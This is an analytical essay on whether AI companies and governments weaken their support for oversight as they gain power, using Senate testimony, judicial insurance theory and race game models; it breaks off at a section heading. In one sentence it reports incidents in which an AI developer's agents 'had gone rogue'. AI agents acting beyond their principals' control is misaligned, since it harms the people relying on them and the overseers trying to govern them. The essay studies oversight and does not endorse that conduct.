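# How support for AI oversight changes when companies and governments gain power

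## What it means for a preference about oversight to shift

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license the most capable AI systems (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). Two years later, a different Senate committee asked him how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI would be, and he answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-143*). Between the two hearings, OpenAI's ChatGPT had become one of the most visited websites in the world.

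People often say that politicians call for oversight while out of power, then stop supporting it once they gain power. Oversight here means any arrangement that lets outsiders see, check or stop what a power-holder does. A champion is someone who publicly backs such an arrangement before having to live under it, and an incumbent is whoever currently holds office or leads a market or a technology. The question is whether champions weaken oversight after becoming incumbents, and whether power causes the change. The record is mixed. In September 2026, for example, Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules on the company's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026).

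### The arrangements in dispute

A freedom of information (FOI) law gives the public a right to request government records, and officials must release them unless the law allows them to refuse. According to The Conversation, members of the public, rather than journalists, are the biggest group of users in Britain. An FOI law binds the government that passes it, so it is one of the clearest cases of a power-holder agreeing to outside scrutiny.

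Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models of their time, also make promises about safety. They publish safety frameworks that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. If tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, the framework might require extra protections before release. Lehane writes that OpenAI's framework obliges the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Each company writes its own framework, decides whether the conditions are met, and can change the text. Outsiders can see the promises but have little power to enforce them without a law.

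Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It matters for AI because American states, especially California, have passed rules while Congress has not. Whether preemption strengthens or weakens oversight depends on what the federal law puts in place of the state rules. A company that asks for "one national standard" could want preemption with strict national testing, or preemption and nothing else.

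Pre-release review is government testing of a model before the public can use it. It can be voluntary or required by law, and the law may also let an official block the release. In 2023, Altman proposed the strictest type, a licence that an agency could revoke. By 2026, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, he was urging lawmakers to pay for testing but resisting any move from voluntary review to a mandatory licence. He supported testing in both years, so describing him only as a supporter of testing would miss most of the change in his position.

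### Saying, lobbying, doing and wanting

An actor's "position" on oversight can mean what it says in public, what it lobbies for, what it does, or what its leaders privately want, which outsiders cannot observe.

Stated positions are the easiest to find, in testimony, speeches and blog posts. Lobbied positions appear in written submissions and endorsements of particular bills, but much lobbying happens in meetings that outsiders hear about second-hand. After Altman's 2026 visit, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNBC that they had discussed a "light touch" framework, which leaves it unclear what Altman asked for. Enacted positions are the laws a government passes, repeals or declines to enforce, and the safeguards a company adopts or drops. For example, Lehane reports that OpenAI required its Astra model to pass an alignment evaluation (a check that the model behaves as its developers intend)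 before wider use inside the company.

A hearing gives only a few seconds to each answer, so it helps to compare testimony with written proposals. Two months before Altman's "disastrous" remark, OpenAI had sent the Trump administration a written proposal. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted AI companies to be able to join a federal scheme in return for easier access to government contracts, and that a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, could run it. The company was lobbying for a voluntary arrangement while its chief executive attacked a compulsory one. These positions are consistent, but anyone who had read only the hearing might have concluded that OpenAI just wanted Washington to leave it alone.

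The positions that companies and governments act on probably deserve the most weight, since delaying a product costs far more than giving a speech. But actions can sometimes mislead too. A government can fail to pass a rule it wants because the legislature votes it down, and a company can keep a safeguard it would rather drop because its customers insist on it.

Scholars often take dead politicians' accounts of their own preferences at face value, though few people do so with living ones. *The “Problem of Preferences”*, a study of business groups and the passage of Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, criticizes this practice. Lobby groups misrepresent what they want for many reasons. One reason, which bears directly on AI, is that a group that fears a strong bill may back a weaker alternative even though it would prefer no bill at all. The study's remedy is to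 track how an actor's expressed position changes as its strategic situation changes.

Altman's 2023 testimony was not necessarily more sincere than his 2025 testimony, because both audiences gave him a reason to say what he said. In 2023 he was speaking to senators worried about repeating their mistakes with social media, and in 2025 to a chairman, Ted Cruz, who wanted to clear regulation away. The same uncertainty applies to requests for more regulation. When OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, the company said it wanted to raise the safety bar across the industry. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought this might be only part of the intention. The request would look the same whether or not OpenAI had other motives. The evidence can therefore only show shifts in what an actor says, lobbies for or does.

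### The same actor and the same rule

A reversal is a change of position by the same actor on the same kind of rule, and both conditions are harder to meet than they seem.

*Institutional Flip-Flops*, a paper by the American law professors Posner and Sunstein, describes how people defend a view about an institution with great conviction, then abandon it once it helps the other side. One example is the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority hold up a vote. Posner and Sunstein attribute these reversals to "merits bias", in which short-term political goals make a hard question about institutions seem to have an obvious answer. On that account, a person can be sincere both before and after the change.

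Tushnet (2016), in *Politics as Rational Deliberation or Theater*, replied that most of their examples concern groups such as "Senate Democrats", and that a group can change its position without any member changing their mind. Senate Democrats restricted the filibuster in 2013 after resisting the same reform under George W. Bush. Tushnet lists 34 senators on the Democratic side in 2013–14 who had not been in the Senate in 2005–06. He concedes that at least one Democrat must have switched for the reform to pass. Still, far fewer senators changed their position than the group's reversal suggests.

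Tushnet raised a similar objection to two surveys in which Posner and Sunstein asked some people a question about Bush and others the matching question about Barack Obama. He argued that detecting a flip-flop requires asking the same people both questions, and he guesses that almost none of them would approve of one president and condemn the other. The objection seems only partly right. If people are assigned a question at random, a gap between the groups shows that the president's name affects the answers, but not that any particular person reversed. It therefore can't establish that a particular AI company or prime minister did.

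The Trump administration's undoing of Joe Biden's executive order on AI was a rollback, meaning a weakening of oversight already in force. It was not a reversal, because the new government had never championed the order. Altman is a much better candidate for a reversal, since he ran the same company at both hearings. An organisation can count as one actor as long as the same people lead it, and the case for treating it as one weakens as they leave.

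The second condition is that both statements concern the same rule. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for systems above a capability threshold, said he had future systems in mind, not current models, and wanted open-source projects and start-ups left alone. In 2025 Cruz asked him about heavy-handed, European-style approval. A person could consistently favour the first and oppose the second. Summaries can obscure this difference. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes Altman as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their own systems, which is broader than what Cruz asked about.

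Tushnet counts a difference between two cases as real if it gives a "reasoned basis" for treating them differently, but he admits that this bar is low because a clever lawyer can nearly always find one. A stricter test is what the actor offers instead. Someone who has found a better design will propose another way for outsiders to see, check or stop the same conduct, while someone who wants a weaker rule will offer less. By that standard, the distinction is only a partial defence of Altman. In 2025 he was lukewarm even about having NIST, the government's standards institute, set AI standards, which is a far milder step than a licence, though he did tell another senator that self-regulation was not enough.

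It also matters whom the rule covers. Chris Grayling, a British minister who complained about journalists using freedom of information (FOI) law to generate stories, had used the same law in opposition, when he was requesting information rather than answering requests. An AI rule, by contrast, binds companies and leaves the government's own conduct alone. For a company, the question is whether the proposed rule would cover the company itself. Altman's 2023 request would have covered OpenAI. GeekWire reported that he told senators oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, a group that included his own.

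### Dating a gain in power

A government gains power on the day it takes office, but a company has no equivalent date. You could judge a company's power by whether its model ranks highest, by its revenue or by its number of users, and these can give different answers for the same company.

OpenAI, for example, gained power between the 2023 and 2025 hearings if power is measured by users, but not if it is measured by model ranking. Altman told the 2025 committee that ChatGPT had been "a curiosity" at his first appearance, and that more than 500 million people a week now used it. GPT-4, released two months before the 2023 hearing, was by most accounts the strongest model available at the time, but by 2025 Altman himself was naming Google alongside OpenAI among the makers of the best models. Anyone who says that power changed Altman's mind must therefore mean customers and money, not technical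 leadership.

A company can also gain absolute power while losing relative power. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the revenue run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) also put Anthropic ahead. So when OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026, its run rate had roughly tripled in a year, but it had just lost the lead. These figures fit the view that growth made OpenAI friendlier to regulation, but they also fit the view that falling behind did.

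The month in which Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in revenue is also uncertain. You and Bye put the two companies' combined revenue at around $55 billion at the end of March 2026. Anthropic's had by then more than tripled from $9 billion, so it must have been roughly half the total, which suggests a crossing in the spring. But when customers buy through cloud platforms, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI only its own cut, and counting both the same way would move the date later. An earlier projection by Epoch AI, the research group that also published You and Bye's figures, extended each company's growth trend and got August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. A policy change during those fourteen months could come before or after the overtaking, depending on the estimate.

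The order of events matters because a cause has to come before its effect. If a company softened its rules in January and took the lead in June, its lead did not cause the change, but expecting to lead might have. According to Epoch AI, both companies' internal forecasts implied a crossover in 2026 or 2027, so their managers could plan for it. Showing that a company changed its rules in anticipation would require evidence of what the company's leaders expected at the time.

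A long delay causes the opposite problem, because other events in the meantime could also explain the shift. Tony Blair championed transparency when he became British prime minister in 1997. In 2010, three years after leaving office, he called himself a "nincompoop" for passing the Freedom of Information Act. He may have changed his mind years before that remark, and finding out when takes other evidence.

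### What would count as a convincing test

To tell whether a company's or government's preference about oversight has shifted, researchers can compare what it said or did about comparable rules before and after a datable gain in power. This can establish a reversal but not its cause. Identifying the cause also requires a comparison with a similar company or government that faced the same events but did not gain power.

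Suppose a company backs eight of ten proposed rules, takes the lead, and then backs three. Over the same period, a similar company that never took the lead goes from eight to five. If the leader would have changed by the same amount without taking the lead, it would have dropped three rules anyway, and power can explain at most the other two. Without the second company for comparison, we would attribute all five to power.

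The other three witnesses at the 2025 hearing, from Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, broadly agreed with Altman about prior approval. Their agreement is weak evidence that the whole industry had moved for some shared reason, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and AMD's chief executive told the senators that her company had deep partnerships with both companies. IBM would be a better comparison. Its witness in 2023 preferred rules on particular uses of AI and said the company had held that view for years, and IBM did not go on to lead the field. If IBM also became more hostile to regulation by 2025, that would count against power as the explanation.

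No comparison between companies fully isolates the effect of gaining power, because in a race one company's gain is another's loss. A developer that falls behind changes too, since it has new reasons to want rules or to fear them.

These shifts may also have serious causes other than gaining power. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* pointed out that a different party held power by 2025 and that governments and industry had backed off talk of AI's dangers since DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had shown how close its models were to America's. Altman himself said he had learned more about how the world works and now feared regulation going too far. OpenAI's move the other way in 2026 also has competing explanations. Lehane attributed the company's new support for some bills to a recent jump in capabilities, while Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*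 (2026) linked its call for national rules to incidents in which its own AI agents had gone rogue. Tushnet thinks senators were similarly learning what the filibuster was good for as politics grew more partisan. People often learn and gain power in the same years, so separating the two effects requires finding actors who learned the same things without gaining power.

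## The view that holding power weakens support for oversight

Oversight constrains whoever is in charge and protects everyone else. A party that supports a strong auditor while in opposition therefore has a reason to withdraw that support once it wins office, even if its principles and its beliefs about auditors stay the same. Political scientists have developed this explanation in some detail, mostly by studying judges and government agencies. Psychologists have a different version, in which power changes the person as well as the incentives.

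### A simple model of the choice

Suppose an actor has to decide now whether to support a form of oversight that will still exist in later years. Let p be the probability that this actor holds power in those years. If it does, oversight costs it c, in delays, embarrassment and blocked plans. If someone else holds power, oversight is worth b to it, because the other side can't act unchecked. The expected value of oversight to this actor is

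(1 − p)b − pc

and the actor should support oversight when (1 − p)b is larger than pc. That happens when p is below b/(b + c).

If b = 4 and c = 6, the threshold is 4/10, or 0.4. A party with a 30% chance of holding power gets 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = +1.0, so it should support oversight. If its chance rises to 80%, it gets 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 6 = −4.0, so it should oppose oversight. Its position changes because its chance of holding power has risen, even though it has learned nothing new about oversight.

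In this model, p is the chance of holding power in the future. A government that expects to lose the next election has a low p and should support oversight fairly strongly, while an opposition party that expects to win by a landslide should already be losing interest in it. Taking office affects support only because it usually raises the chance of holding office later.

The model also assumes that the oversight outlives the government that created it. If the next government has an even chance of abolishing it, b is effectively worth 2 instead of 4, and the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.25, so fewer actors will support oversight. These numbers are only illustrations, and b and c would be very hard to measure for a real AI company.

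### Why rulers put up with judges

The best-developed version of this argument concerns courts. An independent court can strike down a government's favourite policy, so it is odd that governments create such courts or leave them alone. In 1994 the law professor Mark Ramseyer proposed that politicians accept independent judges as a kind of insurance. They put up with rulings they dislike while in office because the same judges will restrain their opponents when those opponents take over. Tom Ginsburg developed this explanation in his work on the new constitutional courts of Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia.

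*When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) models this idea formally and finds that the bargain holds only if elections are competitive enough, the parties care about the future and dislike risk, and the judges are fairly moderate. A court with extreme views makes oversight more burdensome for at least one side, and that side will eventually decide that the protection isn't worth the burden.

The insurance that independent courts offer covers leaders themselves as well as their policies. Former leaders can end up in prison or exile, and a judge who doesn't depend on the new government makes that less likely. In *The Provision of Insurance* (2022), Epperly found that leaders in countries with more independent courts were much less likely to be punished after leaving office, so the insurance seems to work, at least against this kind of risk.

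Other kinds of oversight don't necessarily follow the same pattern. *Shackling Leviathan* (McClean, 2011) found that five democracies adopted freedom of information laws at different times and for different reasons.

### Protecting a policy from the next government

Terry Moe, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to government agencies. A group that wins power can design an agency however it likes, but its opponents may control that agency after the next election. Moe argued that winners therefore constrain the agency with detailed legislation, rigid procedures and court review, and staff it with professionals who will defend their own independence. The winners accept that this makes the agency clumsier for them too, because it protects the agency from their opponents.

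De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, thought that Moe had overlooked how much the chance of losing varies. His first model has two groups that take turns in power at random. The group in power can dismantle the other's programme or leave it alone. A group gets a payoff of 1 when only its own programme stands and a smaller payoff, β, when both do. If either group dismantles the other's programme, both do so whenever they hold power from then on.

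The two groups will keep leaving each other alone only if β is high enough, and the threshold depends on each group's odds of winning. Suppose both groups value the next period at 90% of the current one. With even odds, each group will hold back as long as β is at least 0.55. A group with an 80% chance of winning each time will hold back only if β is at least 0.82. It has little to fear from retaliation, so it needs sharing to be nearly as good as total victory. De Figueiredo concluded that groups hold back because they might lose power.

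In his second model, groups can give something up to make their own programmes permanent. When one side is clearly stronger, only the weaker side does so. This fits the simple model above, because the group that rarely holds power wants to constrain everyone during its brief turn, while the group that expects to return soon would mostly be constraining itself.

Moe and Caldwell added that this kind of protection works in the United States because new laws are hard to pass there. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can repeal the old one's rules. A company's safety framework is closer to the parliamentary case, since whoever runs the company can rewrite it unless something outside the company binds them.

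### A test across 85 democracies

Epperly and Zeng (2024) ran one of the most thorough tests of the insurance theory and released their figures as *Replication Data for The Demand for Insurance*. They argued that earlier researchers had measured only how likely a government was to lose (1 − p in the terms used here) and had ignored how bad losing would be (b).

They measured the chance of losing on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how much of the legislature the opposition controlled and how united it was. They measured the danger of losing by the share of a country's leaders since the Second World War who had gone to prison, gone into exile or died by violence after leaving office. They added 1 to that share and multiplied the result by the first score. If two countries both scored 0.4 for the chance of losing, but one had punished all its former leaders and the other none, their final scores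 would be 0.8 and 0.4.

Epperly and Zeng then compared these scores with a standard estimate of how independent each country's judges were in practice. Their data covered more than 2,200 country-years in 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006. They compared each country with itself over time, so permanent differences between countries could not produce the result. Judges were more independent when politicians had more to fear from losing, and this relationship barely changed after accounting for income and the age of the democracy.

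Weak courts make it easier to jail former leaders, so the causation could run the other way. Epperly and Zeng tried to address this by using two outside influences on politicians' fears: oil production, which helps incumbents stay in office, and how often neighbouring countries had punished their own former leaders. The result held up. Moving from the lower quarter of the scale (0.37) to the upper quarter (0.57) was associated with a large rise in judicial independence, of one standard deviation.

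This evidence is still not conclusive, because oil money could weaken courts in other ways, for instance by letting a government buy off the people who would defend them. A statistical check for such influences returned 0.08, where a value below 0.05 would have indicated a problem. Epperly and Zeng read this as support for their method, but the result is too close to the threshold to be very reassuring. They also treated the cost of independent courts as the same everywhere, which they admit is unrealistic.

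### Where the theory struggles

The assumption about cost matters because a government that might lose an election could have more reason to pressure judges. Popova, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Democracies*, argues that this happens in new democracies, using evidence from Russia and Ukraine around the turn of the century, when Ukraine was becoming more competitive and Russia less so. *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies* examines court rulings on which candidates could register for parliamentary elections and finds that judges were less independent in Ukraine than in Russia. A government that might lose benefits far more from a ruling that keeps a rival off the ballot. In the simple model, c rises as p falls, and these two changes have opposite effects on support for oversight.

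*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2024), which compares 97 countries, similarly finds that political competition was associated with more independent courts in advanced democracies and less independent courts in developing ones. Epperly (2018) repeated the only earlier global test of the theory in democracies and found that the original results came largely from counting countries such as Russia and Kazakhstan as democratic.

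Japan is an awkward case for insurance theory, even among rich democracies. The Liberal Democratic Party ran the country for about four decades, and judges who sided with the opposition in politically sensitive cases tended to get worse postings. The party lost power for a few years in 1993. Insurance theory suggests that politicians should then have wanted more independent judges, since nobody could count on winning any more. Ramseyer, who had proposed the theory, and Rasmusen checked whether the system for promoting judges had changed and found "surprisingly little change" (*The Case for Managed Judges*, 2005). Perhaps politicians expected the old ruling party to return, as it did in 1996, or perhaps they were busy with other things. The chance of losing office alone doesn't seem to be enough to make politicians support independent judges.

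The evidence supports a narrower claim than people usually make. In established democracies, governments that fear losing tend to tolerate more independent courts. The theory explains much less about desperate governments, and nobody designed these tests for companies.

### Reversals without any calculation

Insurance theory assumes that politicians think ahead, but the "institutional flip-flops" Posner and Sunstein describe require almost no foresight. Besides the filibuster, their examples include recess appointments (which let a president fill posts while the Senate is away), executive privilege, and the balance between federal and state power.

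Someone who thinks only about who is in charge today behaves as if p were 0 in opposition and 1 in office. With b = 4 and c = 6, the value they place on oversight falls from +4 to −6 on the day they take over. For someone who thinks ahead, that value would change much less, and they might not switch sides.

Incumbents who are fairly sure they will lose provide a way to tell the two explanations apart. They should support oversight if they see it as insurance against losing power, and oppose it if they are reacting to whatever helps them at the moment. Tushnet's objection that parties' members change is also weaker against the insurance explanation, because new senators inherit their party's electoral prospects.

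### What power does to judgment

The psychological version holds that power changes how people think. Someone who gets used to giving orders may pay less attention to how things look to the people under them, and may come to think they are so competent or well-meaning that outside checks seem pointless. They would then underrate b, because they no longer imagine being subject to someone else's power, and they would resent c more than before.

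*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, reports one of the best-known experiments on how power affects people. They asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About 33% of the students who had written about having power drew it so that it read correctly from their own point of view and backwards to someone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. Galinsky and colleagues took this as a sign that power makes people worse at adopting someone else's perspective.

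*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment, along with nine other psychology studies, with students from 20 universities' participant pools and found no reliable effect. Writing about a memory for a few minutes may be too unlike running a country for this failure to show how power affects governments, but in that case the original result wasn't good evidence about governments either.

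Experiments that give people real control over money seem more relevant. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could choose options that raised their own pay but shrank the group's total. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders with more followers or more options did this more. In the second study, participants who were more honest behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

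Neither experiment measured support for oversight, and the participants were dividing fairly small sums in a laboratory. I think the psychological version is plausible, and it would explain why some leaders seem sincerely baffled by rules they once demanded. But the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the insurance theory, and it isn't needed to explain reversals.

### A lead that lasts

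Elections limit how high p can go, because even a popular government could lose within a decade or so. Powerful AI might remove that limit for whoever controls it. If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, the developer with the best models could improve them faster than its rivals improve theirs, widening its lead. A government with such systems could gain a similar advantage over other states or its own opposition.

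An actor that expected this to happen would put p close to 1, so supporting oversight would make sense only if oversight were very valuable to it when out of power. At p = 0.95, b has to be more than 19 times c, and at p = 0.99, more than 99 times c. The same thing happens in de Figueiredo's model, where a group that is certain to win has no reason to leave its opponent's programme alone.

Before anyone has pulled ahead, the high stakes of AI should instead strengthen support for oversight. Falling permanently behind a rival with far more powerful AI could be much worse than losing an election, so b is larger than in ordinary politics. Suppose b is 20 instead of 4, and c is still 6. The chance of leading above which an actor should oppose oversight then rises from 0.4 to about 0.77. An actor with an even chance of leading gets +7.0 from oversight and should strongly support it. Once its chance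 reaches 95%, the value is −4.7. If this is right, support for binding rules should be strongest while the race is open and should collapse quite suddenly when one competitor becomes confident of winning.

Judging by the record so far, a lasting lead seems unlikely. OpenAI lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic in 2026, and Altman was already naming Google as an equal a year earlier. But the argument depends on what leaders expect. A chief executive who wrongly believed that his company's lead was permanent would have the same reason to drop his support for oversight as one who was right.

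The model also fits companies less well than parties. An opposition party doesn't have to answer requests under a freedom of information law, but a developer in second place usually has to obey the same AI law as the leader. Its net benefit from oversight is what it gains from restraints on the leader minus its own compliance costs. Unless the rule covers only the top systems, trailing companies are therefore less enthusiastic about oversight than the simple model predicts.

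The model also leaves out the ways oversight can benefit whoever holds power. Whittington (2005), in *Interpose Your Friendly Hand*, argues that American leaders have sometimes welcomed an active Supreme Court because sympathetic judges could clear away obstacles to their agenda. An AI developer could similarly want outside testers because they might find a dangerous flaw that its staff had missed. The more a developer fears its own systems, the smaller c becomes and the less p matters.

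Governments that use AI in their own administration may have another reason not to support oversight. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models officials who must make automated decisions reviewable and consistent with the law. This makes abuses easier to spot at first, but it also creates a stable boundary between what gets approved and what doesn't. Later governments can learn to do what they like while staying just inside that boundary. If they do, the oversight that today's government sets up will protect it less and less after it loses power.

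### What still restrains an incumbent

Even so, leaders who drop a commitment may lose voters, customers or employees, and courts may stop them. The model represents these consequences as a penalty for reversing. With b = 4, c = 6 and p = 0.8, keeping oversight leaves the incumbent worse off by 4.0, so any penalty above 4.0 should be enough to prevent a reversal. The disagreement is about how large these penalties are.

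Voters do seem to impose some limits on governments that try to weaken the courts. Engst and Gschwend ran a survey experiment in several countries and found that even a government's supporters were generally less likely to back reforms that undermined the courts in their own side's favour. This reluctance was weaker where politics was more polarised and where people trusted the courts less, which is also where governments are most likely to attempt such reforms.

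Courts can also sometimes defend themselves. Versteeg's *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (2026) examines established democracies where politicians tried to limit the courts after rulings they disliked. Some courts successfully challenged these attempts, and others lost part of their independence. In Judicature's *Current Challenges Facing the Judiciary*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith described the Trump administration's attitude to the lower federal courts since January 2025 as "systemic and purposeful disrespect" and said it had arguably disobeyed some orders. He thought it had behaved somewhat differently towards the Supreme Court. Incumbents may be more selective about which checks they defy than either side of this debate assumes.

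Reputation looks like a weak restraint on AI companies, since most customers are choosing a product and few read Senate testimony. Journalists noticed when Altman changed his position on licensing in 2025, but OpenAI's revenue run rate still roughly tripled over the following year.

Staff have more leverage, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers, but they don't always use it in favour of oversight. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within days, although the board had the legal power to check him. Staff leverage also depends on the company needing its staff. If AI systems take over most of the research, the employees who might object will be easier to replace, at about the time the company has the least to fear from its rivals.

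## The view that competition and new information explain the change

A company or government can change its position on oversight while still wanting the same things, because its choices also depend on what others are doing and on what it believes. A developer that promised in 2023 to stop training dangerous models may have expected its rivals to promise the same, or a law to follow. If neither happened, stopping alone might lose it customers to less careful developers and leave the public hardly any safer. It could then break the promise because of the same values that led it to make it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, this argument was Anthropic's main justification for loosening its safety framework in February 2026.

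### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause development or proceed. The table gives each company's payoff from each outcome, counting everything the company cares about, including safety. Company A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 from pausing and 4 from proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 from pausing and 1 from proceeding. A does better by proceeding whatever B does, so proceeding is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so in this prisoner's dilemma both companies proceed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing together.

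Now suppose a regulator charges any company that proceeds a penalty worth 2. Proceeding then gives a company 2 if its rival pauses and −1 if the rival also proceeds, while pausing gives 3 and 0 respectively. Both companies therefore pause and get 3 each. Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. The rule restricts both companies, but each ends up 2 better off than in the race.

The game explains why a company would break a lone promise, but not why it would make one, since pausing alone was already the worse choice when it made the promise. The game can explain both if the company is afraid of its own system, so that racing ahead of a paused rival is worth 2 instead of 4. Pausing is then better if the rival pauses (3 against 2), but proceeding is still better if the rival proceeds (1 against 0). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race between states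 to build superintelligence would be one.

In a trust dilemma, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a probability q that B will pause, pausing is worth 3q to A and proceeding is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so pausing is better when q is above 0.5. If A put q at 0.7 when it made its promise and at 0.3 three years later, making the promise and later dropping it were both right, even though A's payoffs haven't changed. This is probably the strongest argument for the competition view, because it explains both the promise and the reversal.

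### Whether a lone pause achieves anything

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that pausing alone achieves nothing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three developers racing from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when all three put half their computing power into improving their models. If one of them cuts this work almost to nothing, the other two reduce their share to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. The same limit on all three would lower the risk to 6%. A lone pause therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common limit would.

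Gan also calculated how much safety each developer would demand in return for another month's delay. In the race, the delay would have to cut the accumulated hazard by 0.083. If the three developers decided together, 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the commercial prize for leading, and a little from each developer counting only a third of the danger it adds. These figures are only illustrative, because Gan took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of the competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. But if a lone pause cut the risk of catastrophe by anything like 18 percentage points, a company that cared a lot about the public wouldn't value it at zero.

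Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that two firms may hold back without any rule, even if they care only about profit. In their model, the firms watch each other and keep adjusting their speed, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The danger grows as the more advanced firm gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader stops at a certain distance ahead of safety research and waits, even while the other firm catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide unreleased systems.

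So a leading company can't easily claim both that the danger is very high and that it can't be the first to stop. It might still be able to defend both claims, because real races have more than two companies, and a rival that dismisses the danger may overtake it.

A company that thinks the danger is low, however, isn't in a dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careful players can each expect 59 points over the whole race, and two reckless players 68 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that accumulated risk wipes out their winnings. Recklessness is worse for both only when p is above about 13%. A company that puts the risk below that would prefer the race to a common pause, so blaming its rivals would be an excuse.

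### What a company should lobby for

If a company drops its promise to pause because of competition, it should still want everyone to pause, so it should lobby for a rule that binds all developers, including itself. Outsiders can check whether it does by comparing the old promise with the bills the company endorses, the amendments it requests and the bills it pays lobbyists to stop. If it asks only for a law requiring developers to publish safety reports, it is asking for much less than it once promised.

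A company could fail this test for innocent reasons, such as fearing that an ambitious bill would keep a modest one from passing. It could also pass insincerely by demanding a strict law that it knows Congress won't enact. How hard a company works to get the rule helps to separate these cases. In the game above, the rule is worth 2 to each company, so a company that wants it should be willing to spend money or risk goodwill to get it.

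In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes its statement that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. This is the reasoning of the two-company game, but the signers asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, agreed.

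Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each company still has as much to gain from racing as before. The White House may not have wanted anything stronger, so the accord is weaker evidence of what the companies want than their lobbying is.

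Companies could also try to make a deal without waiting for a law. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked them to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that third parties could verify. But a refusal wouldn't prove bad faith. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge collapses because each developer gains by speeding up again. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also face antitrust problems.

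A company that lobbies for a common rule may be acting out of self-interest rather than public spirit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that keep racing even when they expect to lose by it, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they raced. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms may support regulation because common limits relieve the pressure to cut safety to keep up.

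Another way to test the competition view is to look at what happens when a company's lead grows. In the simple insurance model, a company that becomes confident of staying ahead should lose interest in oversight. The competition view implies the opposite for a joint pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates when a frontrunner would rather pause alongside its rival than race. The frontrunner should pause if

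C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)) − 1

Suppose that winning safely is worth 1 and losing is worth 2 less. A side that wins by racing has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and racing while its rival pauses doubles the frontrunner's odds of winning. If the frontrunner has a 50% chance of winning when both sides behave alike, and its rival pauses, it should pause too only if a catastrophe would cost at least 4. If that chance is 90%, the threshold falls to 0, because the frontrunner has little left to gain by racing.

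Competition is a poor explanation if a company's support for common limits fades as its lead grows. It is more plausible if support grows with the lead, although a pause that keeps everyone at their current position also protects the leader.

### Learning from experience

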